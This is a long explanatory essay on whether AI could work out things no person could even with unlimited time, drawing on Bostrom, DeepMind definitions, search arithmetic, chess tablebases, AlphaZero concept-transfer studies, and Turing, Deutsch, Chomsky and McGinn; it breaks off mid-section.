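# Whether AI Could Work Out Things No Person Could, Even With Unlimited Time

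## What is being claimed, and what "unlimited time" means

Computers have long calculated faster than people, and the AI models of 2026 draw on more fields than anyone could study in a lifetime. Forecasters disagree about whether future systems will only extend these advantages or will also reach conclusions that no person could reach, even with unlimited time. "Superintelligence", the usual word for a system that far outperforms people across most kinds of thinking, covers both possibilities. A forecast that superintelligence will cure a disease can mean either that it will find a cure sooner than people would or that it will find one people never could.

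The answer may depend on the subject. Everything a mathematical proof needs follows from definitions and axioms, so finding one takes only thought. Work on the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the prime numbers, needs no laboratory. A drug, however, acts in a body that nobody has fully measured. Someone who thinks about a new compound for a thousand years may still lack a fact that nobody has recorded, such as how quickly a particular liver enzyme breaks it down.

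### Speed, numbers and quality

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence. One of them, speed superintelligence, does what a human mind does, but several orders of magnitude faster. Bostrom's example is a software copy of a human brain. At 10,000 times normal speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it would do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. Given enough time, the original brain could have had every thought the faster copy has.

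A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any person or existing organisation. It does best on work that can be split into parts for separate teams to do in parallel and check independently, such as building a space shuttle. Bostrom imagines a planet with present-day technology and a million times Earth's population. If one person in ten billion is as gifted as Newton or Einstein, 700,000 such people would be alive there at once. Here, "breadth" means this advantage of numbers together with the advantage of knowing many fields.

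In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), Bostrom had earlier used the term more narrowly, to mean a single intellect much smarter than the best human brains. Companies and the scientific community didn't qualify. Once the term includes collectives, a prediction of superintelligence no longer implies anything about how well a single mind can think.

The claim concerns quality superintelligence, meaning a system that is at least as fast as a human mind and whose thinking is far better in quality. No such system is known, so Bostrom argues by comparison. Elephants and whales probably have more raw computing power in their brains than people do, but they have no mathematics. Some people with otherwise ordinary minds cannot recognise a simple tune, which suggests that particular talents depend on particular brain circuitry. There could then be talents that no human has. A mind with one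 of them might solve problems that would defeat any number of ordinary people, especially problems whose parts are so interdependent that nobody can check one step by itself. It would do this through greater insight, meaning the ability to find the idea that makes a problem tractable, rather than by trying more options or trying them faster. Bostrom says only that these problems are beyond the reach of speed and numbers "for all practical purposes", which is a weaker claim than saying they are out of reach forever.

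A more recent definition depends on a system's output, not on how the system produces it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, defines artificial superintelligence as a system that outperforms large groups of human experts on virtually every task. The system should reliably beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to 2010 technology because they could otherwise build a superintelligence first and have it solve the problem.

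This definition doesn't require insight that people lack. Genewein and colleagues allow one superintelligence to consist of millions of copies working in parallel, so a very large, fast staff of competent machine engineers could qualify. A larger human team with fifty years might still match it. Genewein and colleagues also consider a stricter definition, under which a system counts only if it does as well alone as with a large group of people helping. Speed could also be enough to meet that definition, if the helpers were too slow to contribute.

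*Clarifying and predicting AGI* (2023), by the AI researcher Richard Ngo, defines a (t, n)-AGI as a system that beats any group of n people working together for time t. ("AGI", artificial general intelligence, usually means a system about as capable as a person across most mental tasks.) Ngo typically uses "superintelligence" to mean a system that beats eight billion people working together for one year. The claim about unlimited time sets n to one and removes the limit on t. So a system could outdo everyone alive working for a year and still produce nothing that one person couldn't work out in a million years.

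### The unlimited-time test

The test is whether one healthy, motivated person with endless time, paper and the same data as the AI would eventually get the answer. DragonGod, in *why do people think humans are stupid*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, holds that the answer is always yes, since an intelligent person with enough motivation, resources and time can grasp anything. The physicist David Deutsch has a more developed argument for a similar view. One commenter asked at what IQ this stops being true, and doubted that every human, given eternal youth and a laptop, would invent quantum physics. The disagreement is partly about minds and partly about the terms of the test, which change the answer considerably.

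Bostrom notes that a human-like mind might go mad or fall into a rut over thousands of years of experience, and that a mind with finite memory must eventually forget one thing for each new thing it learns. The test rules out madness and boredom by assuming that the person stays "healthy". Written notes make up for some of the forgetting, but the person still has to hold enough in mind at once to see how the notes fit together.

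"Endless" is more of a problem, because taken literally it makes theorems too easy. A person could write out every possible string of symbols in order of length, check whether each is a valid proof, and so reach every theorem that has a proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols there are about 10<sup>1,699</sup> strings of 1,000 characters, so nobody would finish in the lifetime of the universe, but the literal test has no time limit. A person with enough paper can also carry out by hand any calculation that a computer can, including all the arithmetic inside an AI model. Bostrom accepts this but replies that someone with an IQ of 85 could learn to follow such steps and would presumably still not develop general relativity. A participant in *Superintelligence 5*, a 2014 online reading group on the book, distinguished carrying out the right procedure from working out which procedure to carry out.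 The test is relevant to insight only if the person has to find the method and blind listing does not count.

It also matters whether the subject is one person or a civilisation. Another commenter on DragonGod's post imagined an all-powerful being that locks someone in a simulated universe with eternal youth, limitless resources and everything humanity has ever written. There is a way out, which is obvious to the being. The prisoner may summon companions, but nobody smarter than himself. One reader answered that he could not solve this and would instead have children and found a society. That changes the test, because his descendants may be cleverer than he is. A civilisation keeps producing new minds, some with rare gifts, and each generation builds on the concepts of the last. So showing that humanity could work something out in a million years would not show that any particular person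 could.

Letting the person use computers also blurs the comparison. An ordinary calculator or a library of existing software adds speed and memory but leaves the thinking to the person. If the person can write any software, however, they could use their endless time to build an AI and ask it, which is the loophole that Genewein and colleagues closed with their 2010 rule. A fair test has to specify in advance which machines are allowed.

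For the drug, the most important condition is whether the person may run new experiments. If so, with endless time they could give one compound after another to one patient after another until something worked, and success would show little besides patience. A fast machine gains less from experiments than it might seem because, as a participant in *Superintelligence 5* pointed out, a superintelligent drug developer would at first still have to wait years to see how the drug affected people. A comparison of thinking alone must therefore give both sides the same data and let neither collect more.

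A person who cannot find an answer may still follow it easily when shown it. *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics* (2026) describes a different case, in which people can confirm that a machine's strategy succeeded but cannot follow why it did. According to the paper, people understand a strategy by breaking it into steps small enough for a human mind, and some strategies may not break up that way. Finding, following and checking an answer are separate abilities, so someone who says that an AI's result is "beyond people" could mean that people lack any one of them.

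### Four readings of the claim

With these terms fixed, the statement that AI will work out things people cannot has four readings:

1. AI gets there sooner than a person would. A spreadsheet adds up a year of shop receipts in under a second, and a clerk with a pencil gets the same total in a week.
2. AI gets there where only a very large group of people would. An encyclopaedia that covers every trade and every science takes thousands of contributors, because no editor can master all of it.
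3. AI gets there where people could follow the answer but would never find it. An audience may have no idea how a conjuror does a trick, and understand it at once when somebody shows them the hidden pocket.
4. AI gets there where people could not even follow the answer. A dog benefits from its vaccination, and no explanation will convey to the dog what the needle was for.

The everyday cases illustrate the relations only loosely. For instance, a determined audience member might well work out the trick, whereas under the reading no person ever would.

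Speed superintelligence fits the receipts example, and collective superintelligence fits the encyclopaedia example. Either one satisfies DeepMind's definition. Quality superintelligence is harder to place, because a mind that finds in an afternoon an idea that people would need ten thousand years to find is much better at thinking than they are, yet it still falls under the first reading. Only under the last two readings would a person fail even with unlimited time. The encyclopaedia is hard to classify because a single immortal editor might or might not complete it, depending on how much of the work is gathering facts and how much is seeing connections between fields that one person cannot keep in mind at once.

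Many forecasts do not depend on which reading is true. How soon AI speeds up research, or how much office work it takes over, is mostly a matter of speed, breadth and cost. A commenter on DragonGod's post said they had no idea whether a machine could think a thought no human ever could, and that the answer makes no difference to the risks from AI or for any other practical purpose. That seems right about risk in general, since a rival that does a century of work in a month is formidable whether or not humans could ever have the same ideas, but it seems less right about some specific forecasts.

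One of these is how much a system could do before it had laboratories, when it could read what people have published and think about it. If its advantage is speed, it would quickly reach whatever patient people would eventually have deduced from the same record, and then it would need new measurements, as they would. If it also has ideas that no person would ever have, it could get further on the same record, but we can't measure how much further directly from human performance. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares discuss the fast case in *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, part of the online material for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They imagine a civilisation of copies of Marie Curie, John von Neumann and other exceptional people, all running at 10,000 times human speed. Its members would notice that waiting for experimental results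 was their main bottleneck, and would work to shorten the wait. Yudkowsky and Soares add that they could sometimes skip the tests by taking their ten best guesses about how the world works and building a device that works under all of them. None of this requires a thought that people could not have. In medicine, the corresponding forecast is how many clinical trials better thinking could replace.

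Forecasts about human oversight depend on a different boundary, between what people can follow and what they can't. Engineers who can follow a machine's design can look for faults before anyone builds it; otherwise, they have to judge the design by testing what the machine does.

### Models, hypotheses and bits

The knowledge and skills a system has before any experiment come largely from its training. Most leading systems are built around large language models, networks with billions of adjustable numbers. In the first stage of training, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each fragment that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the fragment that actually came next. Developers repeat this over a large part of the text on the internet. They then add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks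 such as mathematics problems and an algorithm reinforces whatever led to success.

The finished model's numbers normally stay fixed while people use it. The model produces one fragment at a time and reads its own output back in, so developers can give it more time to think by letting it write out more working before it answers. They can also run many copies at once and give them tools such as web search. Genewein and colleagues list exact copying as a lasting advantage of digital minds, and continual learning, the ability to keep learning from new experience, as a weakness of present models.

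A hypothesis is a possible account of how things are, definite enough to give a probability to what an observer will see. Suppose that one hypothesis gives a patient on a new drug an 80% chance of recovering within a week, and that a rival hypothesis, under which the drug does nothing, gives 40%. The rule for learning from evidence is to multiply the odds between the hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to what happened:

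new odds = old odds × P(observation | drug works) / P(observation | drug does nothing)

Each recovery doubles the odds that the drug works (0.8/0.4), and each failure to recover cuts them to a third (0.2/0.6). The calculation needs odds to start from. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical ideal, a reasoner that no computer could fully run, which starts with every computable hypothesis and gives simpler ones more weight.

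Bits measure how far evidence narrows the possibilities. One bit halves a set of equally likely possibilities. Picking one compound from 1,024 equally likely candidates takes ten bits, because ten halvings leave one, and picking one from a million takes about twenty. In general, picking one of N equally likely possibilities takes log<sub>2</sub> N bits. An experiment with two possible results yields at most one bit on average, and only when both results were equally likely beforehand does it yield that much. If the experimenters were already rightly 99% sure of the result, the average yield is about 0.08 bits.

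## Telling insight apart from speed and breadth

### How much faster a machine could think

The figure of 10,000 for a machine's possible speed advantage comes from comparing transistors with neurons. A transistor can switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, another part of the online material for their book, Yudkowsky and Soares suppose that a machine needs a thousand switches, one after another, to do the work of one spike (a single firing of a neuron). At a billion switches a second, a transistor would do the work of a million spikes a second, 10,000 times as many as the neuron produces.

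Yudkowsky and Soares consider a thousand steps a generous allowance, but it covers only the spike itself. Nobody knows how many steps a machine would need to work out whether a neuron should fire. Yudkowsky and Soares would be surprised if it took many more than a thousand sequential steps, because brains do most of their work in parallel.

The calculation makes it plausible that physics permits a mind that thinks as people do but thousands of times faster, though it doesn't show that anyone knows how to build one. It counts only steps in sequence, so it leaves open how many transistors would have to work side by side and how much electricity they would use. Yudkowsky and Soares treat any improvement in the quality of thinking as a further advantage. Whether extra speed is enough to solve a problem depends on how quickly the work grows as the problem gets harder.

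### What speed adds to a search

Many problems amount to a chain of choices, such as the moves in a game or the steps in a proof. If there are b options at each step, there are b<sup>d</sup> different chains of d steps. A searcher that can examine N positions at the ends of such chains therefore reaches a depth of

d = log N / log b

With ten options per step, every extra step multiplies the work by ten, so a machine a million times faster can search six steps further in the same time.

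Suppose instead that the speed stays the same and the number of options falls. A budget of 10<sup>12</sup> positions allows 12 steps with ten options each. If the searcher can tell which three of the ten are worth exploring, the same budget allows about 25 steps. Getting that far with all ten options would take 10<sup>25</sup> positions, or ten trillion times the budget. In this picture, insight is the ability to pick out those three options. A given speedup adds a fixed number of steps, whereas cutting the options from ten to three slightly more than doubles the depth, whatever it was before.

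The table gives the time needed by a searcher that examines a million positions a second, counting only the positions at the last step.

| Steps | Ten options | Ten options, a million times faster | Three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 second | a millionth of a second | under a thousandth of a second |
| 12 | 12 days | 1 second | half a second |
| 25 | 300 billion years | 300,000 years | 10 days |

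With enough speed, the faster machine can match the more discerning one on small problems but not on large ones. At 12 steps, both finish within about a second, and an observer who saw only the answers could not tell them apart. At 25 steps, the discerning machine takes ten days, while the faster one takes longer than all of recorded history.

The cut also has to be reliable. If the right option survives each cut 99% of the time, it survives all 25 cuts 78% of the time. At 90% per cut, it survives all 25 only 7% of the time. A rough instinct that works well on short problems may therefore be nearly useless on long ones.

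Some insights reduce the number of steps rather than the number of options. Adding up the numbers from 1 to 100 takes 99 additions, unless someone notices that they form 50 pairs that each come to 101. Some methods of sorting n records need about n<sup>2</sup> comparisons, and better ones need about n log<sub>2</sub> n. For a million records, that is a trillion comparisons against 20 million. A user timing the program would notice only that it had become 50,000 times faster, which a faster chip could also explain. Unlike the speedup from a faster chip, however, the speedup from a better method keeps growing with the number of records.

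### Where the cut comes from

Michie (1982), an early researcher in machine learning, compared three ways for a computer to make the same difficult classification in chess. Searching through moves took 7.67 milliseconds and about 2,100 words of computer memory. Looking up the answer in a stored table took 1.12 milliseconds, but the table filled 67,700 words. A set of rules that a program had derived automatically was slightly faster than the table, at 0.96 milliseconds, and almost as compact as the search, at 2,500 words. That combination seems a reasonable sign of insight, since a short set of rules replaces a great deal of searching or storage.

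Rules that a machine has learned may still depend on a great deal of earlier search. *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* describes a Google DeepMind neural network that reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against people. The network does not look ahead at possible moves during a game. DeepMind trained it on ten million games and about 15 billion assessments by Stockfish 16, a chess program that searches heavily. The network's play could therefore look like pure intuition to an observer, even though it depends on Stockfish's earlier search.

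Human experts also prepare in advance. A chess grandmaster considers only four or five moves in a position and rarely looks further than nine half-moves ahead, but may play a thousand games a year and can study other people's games. So there is no sharp line between insight and the stored results of earlier search. A more useful distinction is how widely the stored judgement applies. Unlike a table of answers, which helps only with the positions it contains, a good principle may work in positions that nobody has met before.

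Tomas Pueyo, who writes the newsletter *Uncharted Territories*, argues that intelligence is mostly search. In his view, nearly every thought that people call original applies an existing solution to a new situation, and language models have made those solutions almost effortless to find. That would make insight little more than speed and breadth, but Pueyo also says that somebody has to notice a problem before anyone can search for its solution, and that a person's advantage then lies in choosing what to ask. That choice determines which of countless possible searches anyone carries out. He may well be right that most new ideas recombine old ones, but there are so many possible combinations that a thinker still needs some way to choose among them.

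### When breadth might become a difference in kind

The same arithmetic applies to the simplest kind of breadth, having many copies. A million copies that divide a search evenly can do at most what one copy could do at a million times the speed, so with ten options per step, they can search at most six steps deeper. They gain less if each step has to wait for the result of the one before. Identical copies are also likely to overlook the same things. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's new chess engine beats its famous AlphaZero* describes DeepMind's AZdb, which gets around this by combining versions of the chess program AlphaZero that prefer different openings and pawn structures. The team outperforms a single AlphaZero. Grandmasters similarly prepare for important games by working with strong players of different styles.

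Knowledge of many fields is harder to replace with speed. Among 1,000 specialities there are 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. Someone who masters three specialities covers three of the pairs and one of the groups, while a system trained on the literature of all 1,000 could cover every one. Perfect recall also helps, because the fact that connects two fields may be one that a human reader passed over years ago. Two human experts can cover any pair of fields between them, but someone must first suspect a connection and introduce them, a step that isn't needed when one machine holds both fields in memory. Most of the groups of three presumably lead nowhere, so the machine would still need insight to choose among them.

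People disagree about whether these advantages add up to a difference in kind. Skeptics can point out that each advantage is more of something people already have. People can take notes to extend their memory, consult colleagues to extend their knowledge, and work longer to make up for not being able to copy themselves. On this view, the difference would still be one of degree even if a machine could solve in a week what would take human scientists centuries.

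The case for a difference in kind depends mostly on working memory, the amount a mind can hold at once. Some abstractions may be too large for a person to hold in mind. A mind that could treat one of them as a single object could combine it with others, as people combine numbers without thinking about how numbers are constructed. Written notes would not obviously give a person the same ability.

A toy example shows what each side gets right. Ten switches control a lamp, which is on whenever an odd number of the switches are on. If the switches are set at random, someone who can attend to only nine of them will never find a pattern, because the settings of any nine carry no information about the lamp. Someone who can take in all ten at least has a chance. But a person who thinks of going along the row and noting whether the number of "on" switches so far is odd or even has to remember only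 one word at a time. So paper and a good procedure can replace a large working memory, provided that someone comes up with the procedure. The two sides disagree about whether every problem has a procedure of this kind that a person could eventually find, and nobody has shown this either way. If some problems don't, breadth is a difference in kind for them.

### Endgame tables

Chess endgame tablebases are an example of search with almost no insight. A tablebase lists every position with a given small set of pieces, and the result of each if both sides play perfectly. A program builds it backwards, without needing to judge what makes a position good. It starts with the positions in which Black is already checkmated, then adds those in which White can give mate at once, then those in which Black cannot prevent this, and so on until no more positions connect to a mate.

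*Op1*, a post by the free chess site Lichess, describes a recent table of eight-piece positions. The table fills 63 tebibytes and covers about 5 × 10<sup>14</sup> positions. That is only 1.3% of all the legal ones, but it includes roughly half of those that arise in real games.

These tables contain very long forced wins. ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* (2022) gives the longest known as 262 moves to mate with six pieces and 549 with seven. Among eight-piece endings without pawns, the record was 584 moves, counting only those needed to reach a simpler win. Most of the moves in such a win look aimless to human players, and a grandmaster can hardly explain their purpose better than a beginner can. Nobody has produced an explanation that a person could use during a game.

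A person with unlimited time could build the table by hand. At one position a second, the 4.2 × 10<sup>14</sup> positions with seven pieces would take about 13 million years, so the machine's only advantage here is speed. Yet the person would understand the winning moves no better after finishing. People's failure to understand an answer is therefore poor evidence that the machine had an insight.

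Players have learned from some of the smaller tables. In 1978 the US champion Walter Browne tried to win with a queen against a rook while a computer defended using a table. The position could be won in 31 moves, but he failed to win within the 50 that the rules allow. He then studied the ending and, later that month, won a second game from a different position by capturing the rook on the fiftieth move. Chess manuals now break the win into stages, most of which a strong player can learn.

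*A Database as a Second* describes a similar case from the 1992 Linares tournament. Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to an ending with two bishops against a knight. Timman studied published computer analysis of that ending during the break and won. The article notes that the tables had otherwise had little effect on grandmaster play. The 500-move wins may also contain principles that nobody has extracted yet. It's also possible that they contain none, and that no description of how to win is much shorter than the table itself.

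### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

Go and chess programs built on neural networks combine search with learned judgement. DeepMind's AlphaGo, for example, used neural networks to pick out promising moves and a search to look ahead from them. Its 37th move in the second game of its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol surprised both Lee and the commentators, and people still cite it as evidence that a machine had an original idea. We can't tell from their surprise whether the networks or the search was responsible for the move. To find out, one would have to turn off the search and check whether the networks still favoured it.

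AlphaZero, a successor that learned chess by playing against itself, was a better place to look for ideas. It had never seen a human game, yet McGrath and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts represented inside its network. Much of its judgement evidently overlaps with what people had already worked out.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero uses but human players don't, and tried to teach them to grandmasters. Their paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, appeared in *PNAS* in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

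AlphaZero's network turns each position into thousands of internal numbers. Schut and colleagues treated a concept as a direction among these numbers, so that a position can have more or less of it. To find a concept, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search rated best with inferior lines from the same search, looking for a simple direction on which positions scored higher throughout the best line than in the inferior ones.

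This produced many candidate concepts, including familiar ideas and patterns that applied to only one position. Schut and colleagues then checked which concepts they could teach to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on positions that illustrated a concept and testing it on positions it had not seen. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They discarded 27.1% of the rest because AlphaZero's games did not account for those concepts consistently better than human games did.

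Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the last stage. Each tried to solve a set of puzzles, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before study | After study |
|---|---|---|
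| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Altogether they went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 51. Of the 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero moved the bishop to a different square first, provoking Black into attacking it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour, which seems to waste time, helps White several moves later, when White can give up the queen for a bishop and a knight. The pawn's advance has left Black's king exposed enough for the sacrifice to work, and without that advance White would be losing. Players already knew about provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen, but it was new to combine them in a position where neither follows from human principles.

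This is decent evidence that AlphaZero had ideas that strong players lacked and could learn. A grandmaster cannot search millions of positions, so whatever they learned must have been compact enough to help someone who searches slowly. But the study is small, and Schut and colleagues call it a proof of concept. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, and the first round may have prompted the grandmasters to look for strange moves. The study also had no comparison group that studied other positions from AlphaZero's games.

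The study also does not show that people would never have found these ideas. Even with limited time, the grandmasters matched AlphaZero's move in a quarter of the puzzles before seeing any of its solutions. The study provides even less evidence about ideas that people could not follow, because Schut and colleagues deliberately kept only concepts that could be taught, at least to another network. The result therefore fits the third reading better than the fourth, and it is also compatible with the first.

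A later discovery in Go showed that a superhuman program's judgement can be excellent in most positions and badly wrong in some. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games, although it did not play Go well in general. It won by luring KataGo into serious blunders, where KataGo's learned judgement was wrong and its search did not correct the error. The attacking program found this strategy first, and human experts then understood it well enough to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help. The strategy also worked against other Go programs, and KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers had trained it to defend against the attack.

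### Judging a surprising result

The usual mistake is to infer insight from a surprising result without asking how much search produced it. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-million chance of success and a machine makes ten million attempts. It will almost certainly succeed at least once, and on average about ten times. Someone who sees one of the successes and none of the failures may reasonably find it inspired. Surprise depends on what the audience expected, and the moves in a chess endgame tablebase surprise even experts, although they are computed by exhaustive search.

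Judging a discovery, such as the AI proofs of 2026, requires knowing how many attempts it took (including failures), how much search went into the training, and whether the same idea helps with the next problem. A system has probably found an idea if it needs fewer attempts on related problems, but probably not if it needs another ten million each time.

A machine's use of search is also not enough reason to dismiss its result as brute force. Mathematicians search too, trying many approaches that fail and rarely publishing the failures. In the earlier example with ten options per step, no searcher could realistically be fast enough to try every sequence of 25 steps. A system that regularly solves problems of that length, without being given the answers or a list of moves worth trying, must have found a way to narrow the options or shorten the chain.

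## Whether a person with unlimited time could understand anything

Even if no realistic amount of search could replace an idea a machine has found, a person with endless time might still come up with it, or at least follow it once the machine explained it. The main argument that people could always do this has two steps. The first, from the mathematician Alan Turing, is that someone with pencil and paper can carry out any computer program, and therefore whatever an AI does. The second, from David Deutsch, is that people can understand anything that has an explanation, given enough time and memory. If both steps hold, people could follow any answer that has an explanation, and the fourth reading is false for all such answers. The third reading is false only if a person who could follow an idea would also eventually come up with it.

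### Running an AI by hand

In 1936 Turing analysed how a clerk calculates on squared paper. At each step the clerk reads one symbol and looks up the rule for that symbol and the clerk's current "state", which marks the clerk's place in the rule book. The rule gives a symbol to write, a direction to move one square, and the next state. Turing proved that one fixed set of rules, called universal, can do the work of any other set if the clerk first copies that other set onto the paper. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he gave the clerk a book of rules and unlimited paper. Nobody has built a computer that can do a calculation the clerk could not eventually do.

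The set of rules can also be very small. In 1962 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky described a universal set of rules with seven states and four symbols. Its table has 28 entries, few enough that a patient child could learn to use it.

The same child could therefore run an AI model, given long enough. Suppose the model uses 100 billion of its numbers for each fragment of text and does one multiplication and one addition with each number. That makes 200 billion operations per fragment. In a sample conversation Turing imagined, the respondent takes about 30 seconds to add two five-digit numbers. The table uses that speed for every operation and assumes the person never sleeps.

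| Text produced | One person | Eight billion people who divide the work perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| One fragment | 190,000 years | 12 minutes |
| A reply of 1,000 fragments | 190 million years | 9 days |
| 100,000 fragments of working before a reply | 19 billion years | 2.4 years |

The last figure for one person exceeds the age of the universe. Copying out the model's numbers at 500 to a page would take 200 million pages.

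So "in principle" here means only that no single step is too hard, not that anyone could finish. The unlimited-time test allows 19 billion years, but at the end the clerk has only the machine's reply, which anyone could have got at the start by asking the machine. If eight billion people shared the work, none of them would need to know what the question was, or even what language it was in.

Deutsch himself uses a stricter standard in *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), where a computer is universal only if it can imitate other computers without needing impracticably large resources. Turing's clerk is slower than a chip by roughly the same factor however long the program is. But as far as anyone knows, the extra work the clerk needs to imitate a quantum computer grows exponentially with the size of some problems, so the clerk isn't fully universal by this standard.

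### Deutsch's universal explainers

The second step is in Deutsch's book *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If we would fail even with that help, then in his view Rees's suggestion is "just another claim that the world is not explicable", which Deutsch considers no better than an appeal to the supernatural. He concludes that people are "universal explainers", able to reach any explanation there is.

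He gives a fuller version in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, where he separates the brain's hardware from its software. He argues that the hardware can run any program, limited only by speed and memory. Even if love or mathematical insight required a special piece of brain, that piece would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical signals and chemicals, so a device that computed the same signals could replace it in someone born without it. As for software, he sees no reason to think that any concept is closed to us. An AI as general as a person could therefore differ from us only in speed and memory, and we could use the same technology to catch up.

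People can overcome many supposed limits in the way Deutsch describes. Nobody can picture a space of seven dimensions, but mathematicians routinely prove theorems about such spaces. Deutsch also gives a good reason to think that a small memory need not prevent someone from understanding a large world. In *The Theory of Everything*, the first chapter of *The Fabric of Reality*, he points out that nobody could memorise every observation of the planets, yet many astrophysicists understand the planets' motions as well as anyone does, because general relativity covers all those observations with one fairly simple theory. This helps only where a compact theory exists, and there may be none for something like a 549-move chess ending.

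### Why running a program is not enough

A six-year-old could learn to apply the rules of logic to rows of symbols and reach correct conclusions about the electronics of a transistor. But the child would not know what the symbols meant and could not reconstruct a rule after forgetting it. A monkey with a laptop has a universal computer and more storage than it could ever fill, but it understands no more physics than before. Extra speed and memory evidently help a mind understand more only if it already has something else.

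Deutsch would agree, since he thinks the missing ability is creating explanations, and that every person has it and no ape does. But then Turing's result supports him much less than it seems to. It shows that a person could run the program of a mind that understands quantum gravity, but someone can run a program without understanding anything it produces. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following written rules. A common reply is that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Even if that's right, the mind that understands quantum gravity would be the AI's, running very slowly on paper, and the person running it still wouldn't understand quantum gravity.

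If a device computed the signals of a missing "insight" region in someone's brain, that person might well understand things that were previously out of reach. But the unlimited-time test is about a person with paper, and this person has also gained a new part of their mind. If the device did most of the thinking, we would learn little from the result about what people can understand.

### Why following an answer is not finding it

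Physics students learn general relativity in a term or two, but Einstein took about eight years to find it, and it is unclear how long anyone else would have taken. Whether unlimited time would remove this difference between learning a theory and discovering it depends on how a person's chance of making the discovery changes as the years pass.

Suppose that someone has a 1% chance of hitting on the right idea in each century. The chance of still having missed it after n centuries is 0.99<sup>n</sup>, which falls below 1% after about 46,000 years, so success is practically certain in the end. Now suppose that the person gradually settles into a rut and the chance halves every century. The chances then add up to at most

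1% + 0.5% + 0.25% + … = 2%

however long the person lives. And if the person's way of forming ideas never produces the right one, the chance is zero throughout. Everyone in these examples might follow the answer easily if somebody else supplied it.

Deutsch's argument does not imply that the chance stays level. He told Patel that unlimited horizons do not guarantee "that we will get anywhere", and that a decline could start tomorrow. In *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019), he describes our ancestors as "barely people" for most of our species' history, although he finds no fault with their brains. If he is right about them, an adequate brain can go for a very long time without producing much explanation, and an ancestor who never aged might have gone on making the same stone tools.

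### Chomsky's mysteries and McGinn's closed minds

Others disagree, arguing that human understanding has a definite structure and therefore limits. In *Reflections on Language* (1975), the linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes "problems", which people can approach with concepts they understand reasonably well, from "mysteries", which are as obscure now as when people first raised them. He counts how people choose what to say as a mystery. Linguists have learned a great deal about the rules of grammar but almost nothing about why a speaker uses them to say one thing rather than another.

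Chomsky argues from biology that children can learn a language from a limited number of examples because their minds come prepared for languages of a certain kind. The same preparation would make a very different kind of language hard to learn. He suggests that people's ability to form scientific theories works in a similar way. People can arrive at a rich theory from a little evidence because only certain theories occur to them, but they fail when the true theory is not among these. He usually compares this limit to that of a rat, which can learn many mazes but not one that requires it to turn at every prime-numbered junction.

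If this is right, human insight and its limits have the same source. A searcher who considers only three options out of ten gets much further, but only on problems where the right option is usually one of the three.

The philosopher Colin McGinn gave the idea its usual name, cognitive closure, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989). A mind is closed to a property or theory if it has no way to form the concepts needed to grasp it. Monkeys may be able to grasp things that rats cannot, and people things that monkeys cannot. McGinn thinks people are closed to whatever property of the brain produces consciousness. He argues that we cannot find this property through introspection, which acquaints us with experiences but not with the brain, or through the senses, which acquaint us with the brain only as an object in space. He thinks we cannot infer it either, because theories that explain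 what we perceive introduce only more things of the same general kind.

Neither of them has shown that anything is permanently closed to people. McGinn's last step is doubtful, because scientists have often arrived at concepts quite unlike anything they perceive, such as the fields of quantum physics. A question staying obscure for centuries is also weak evidence, since people in 1800 could have said that about how living things pass on their traits. It's hard to know what better evidence would look like, because a problem people could never solve would probably feel to them much like a very hard one.

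Still, this tradition identifies a kind of limit that adding hardware, as Deutsch proposes, doesn't address. A rat that could remember more junctions in a maze would still lack the concept of a prime number.

### The chimpanzee and quantum theory

Rees's comparison appeals to many people because it seems modest. Chimpanzees don't know that quantum theory exists, so perhaps we too are missing something without knowing it.

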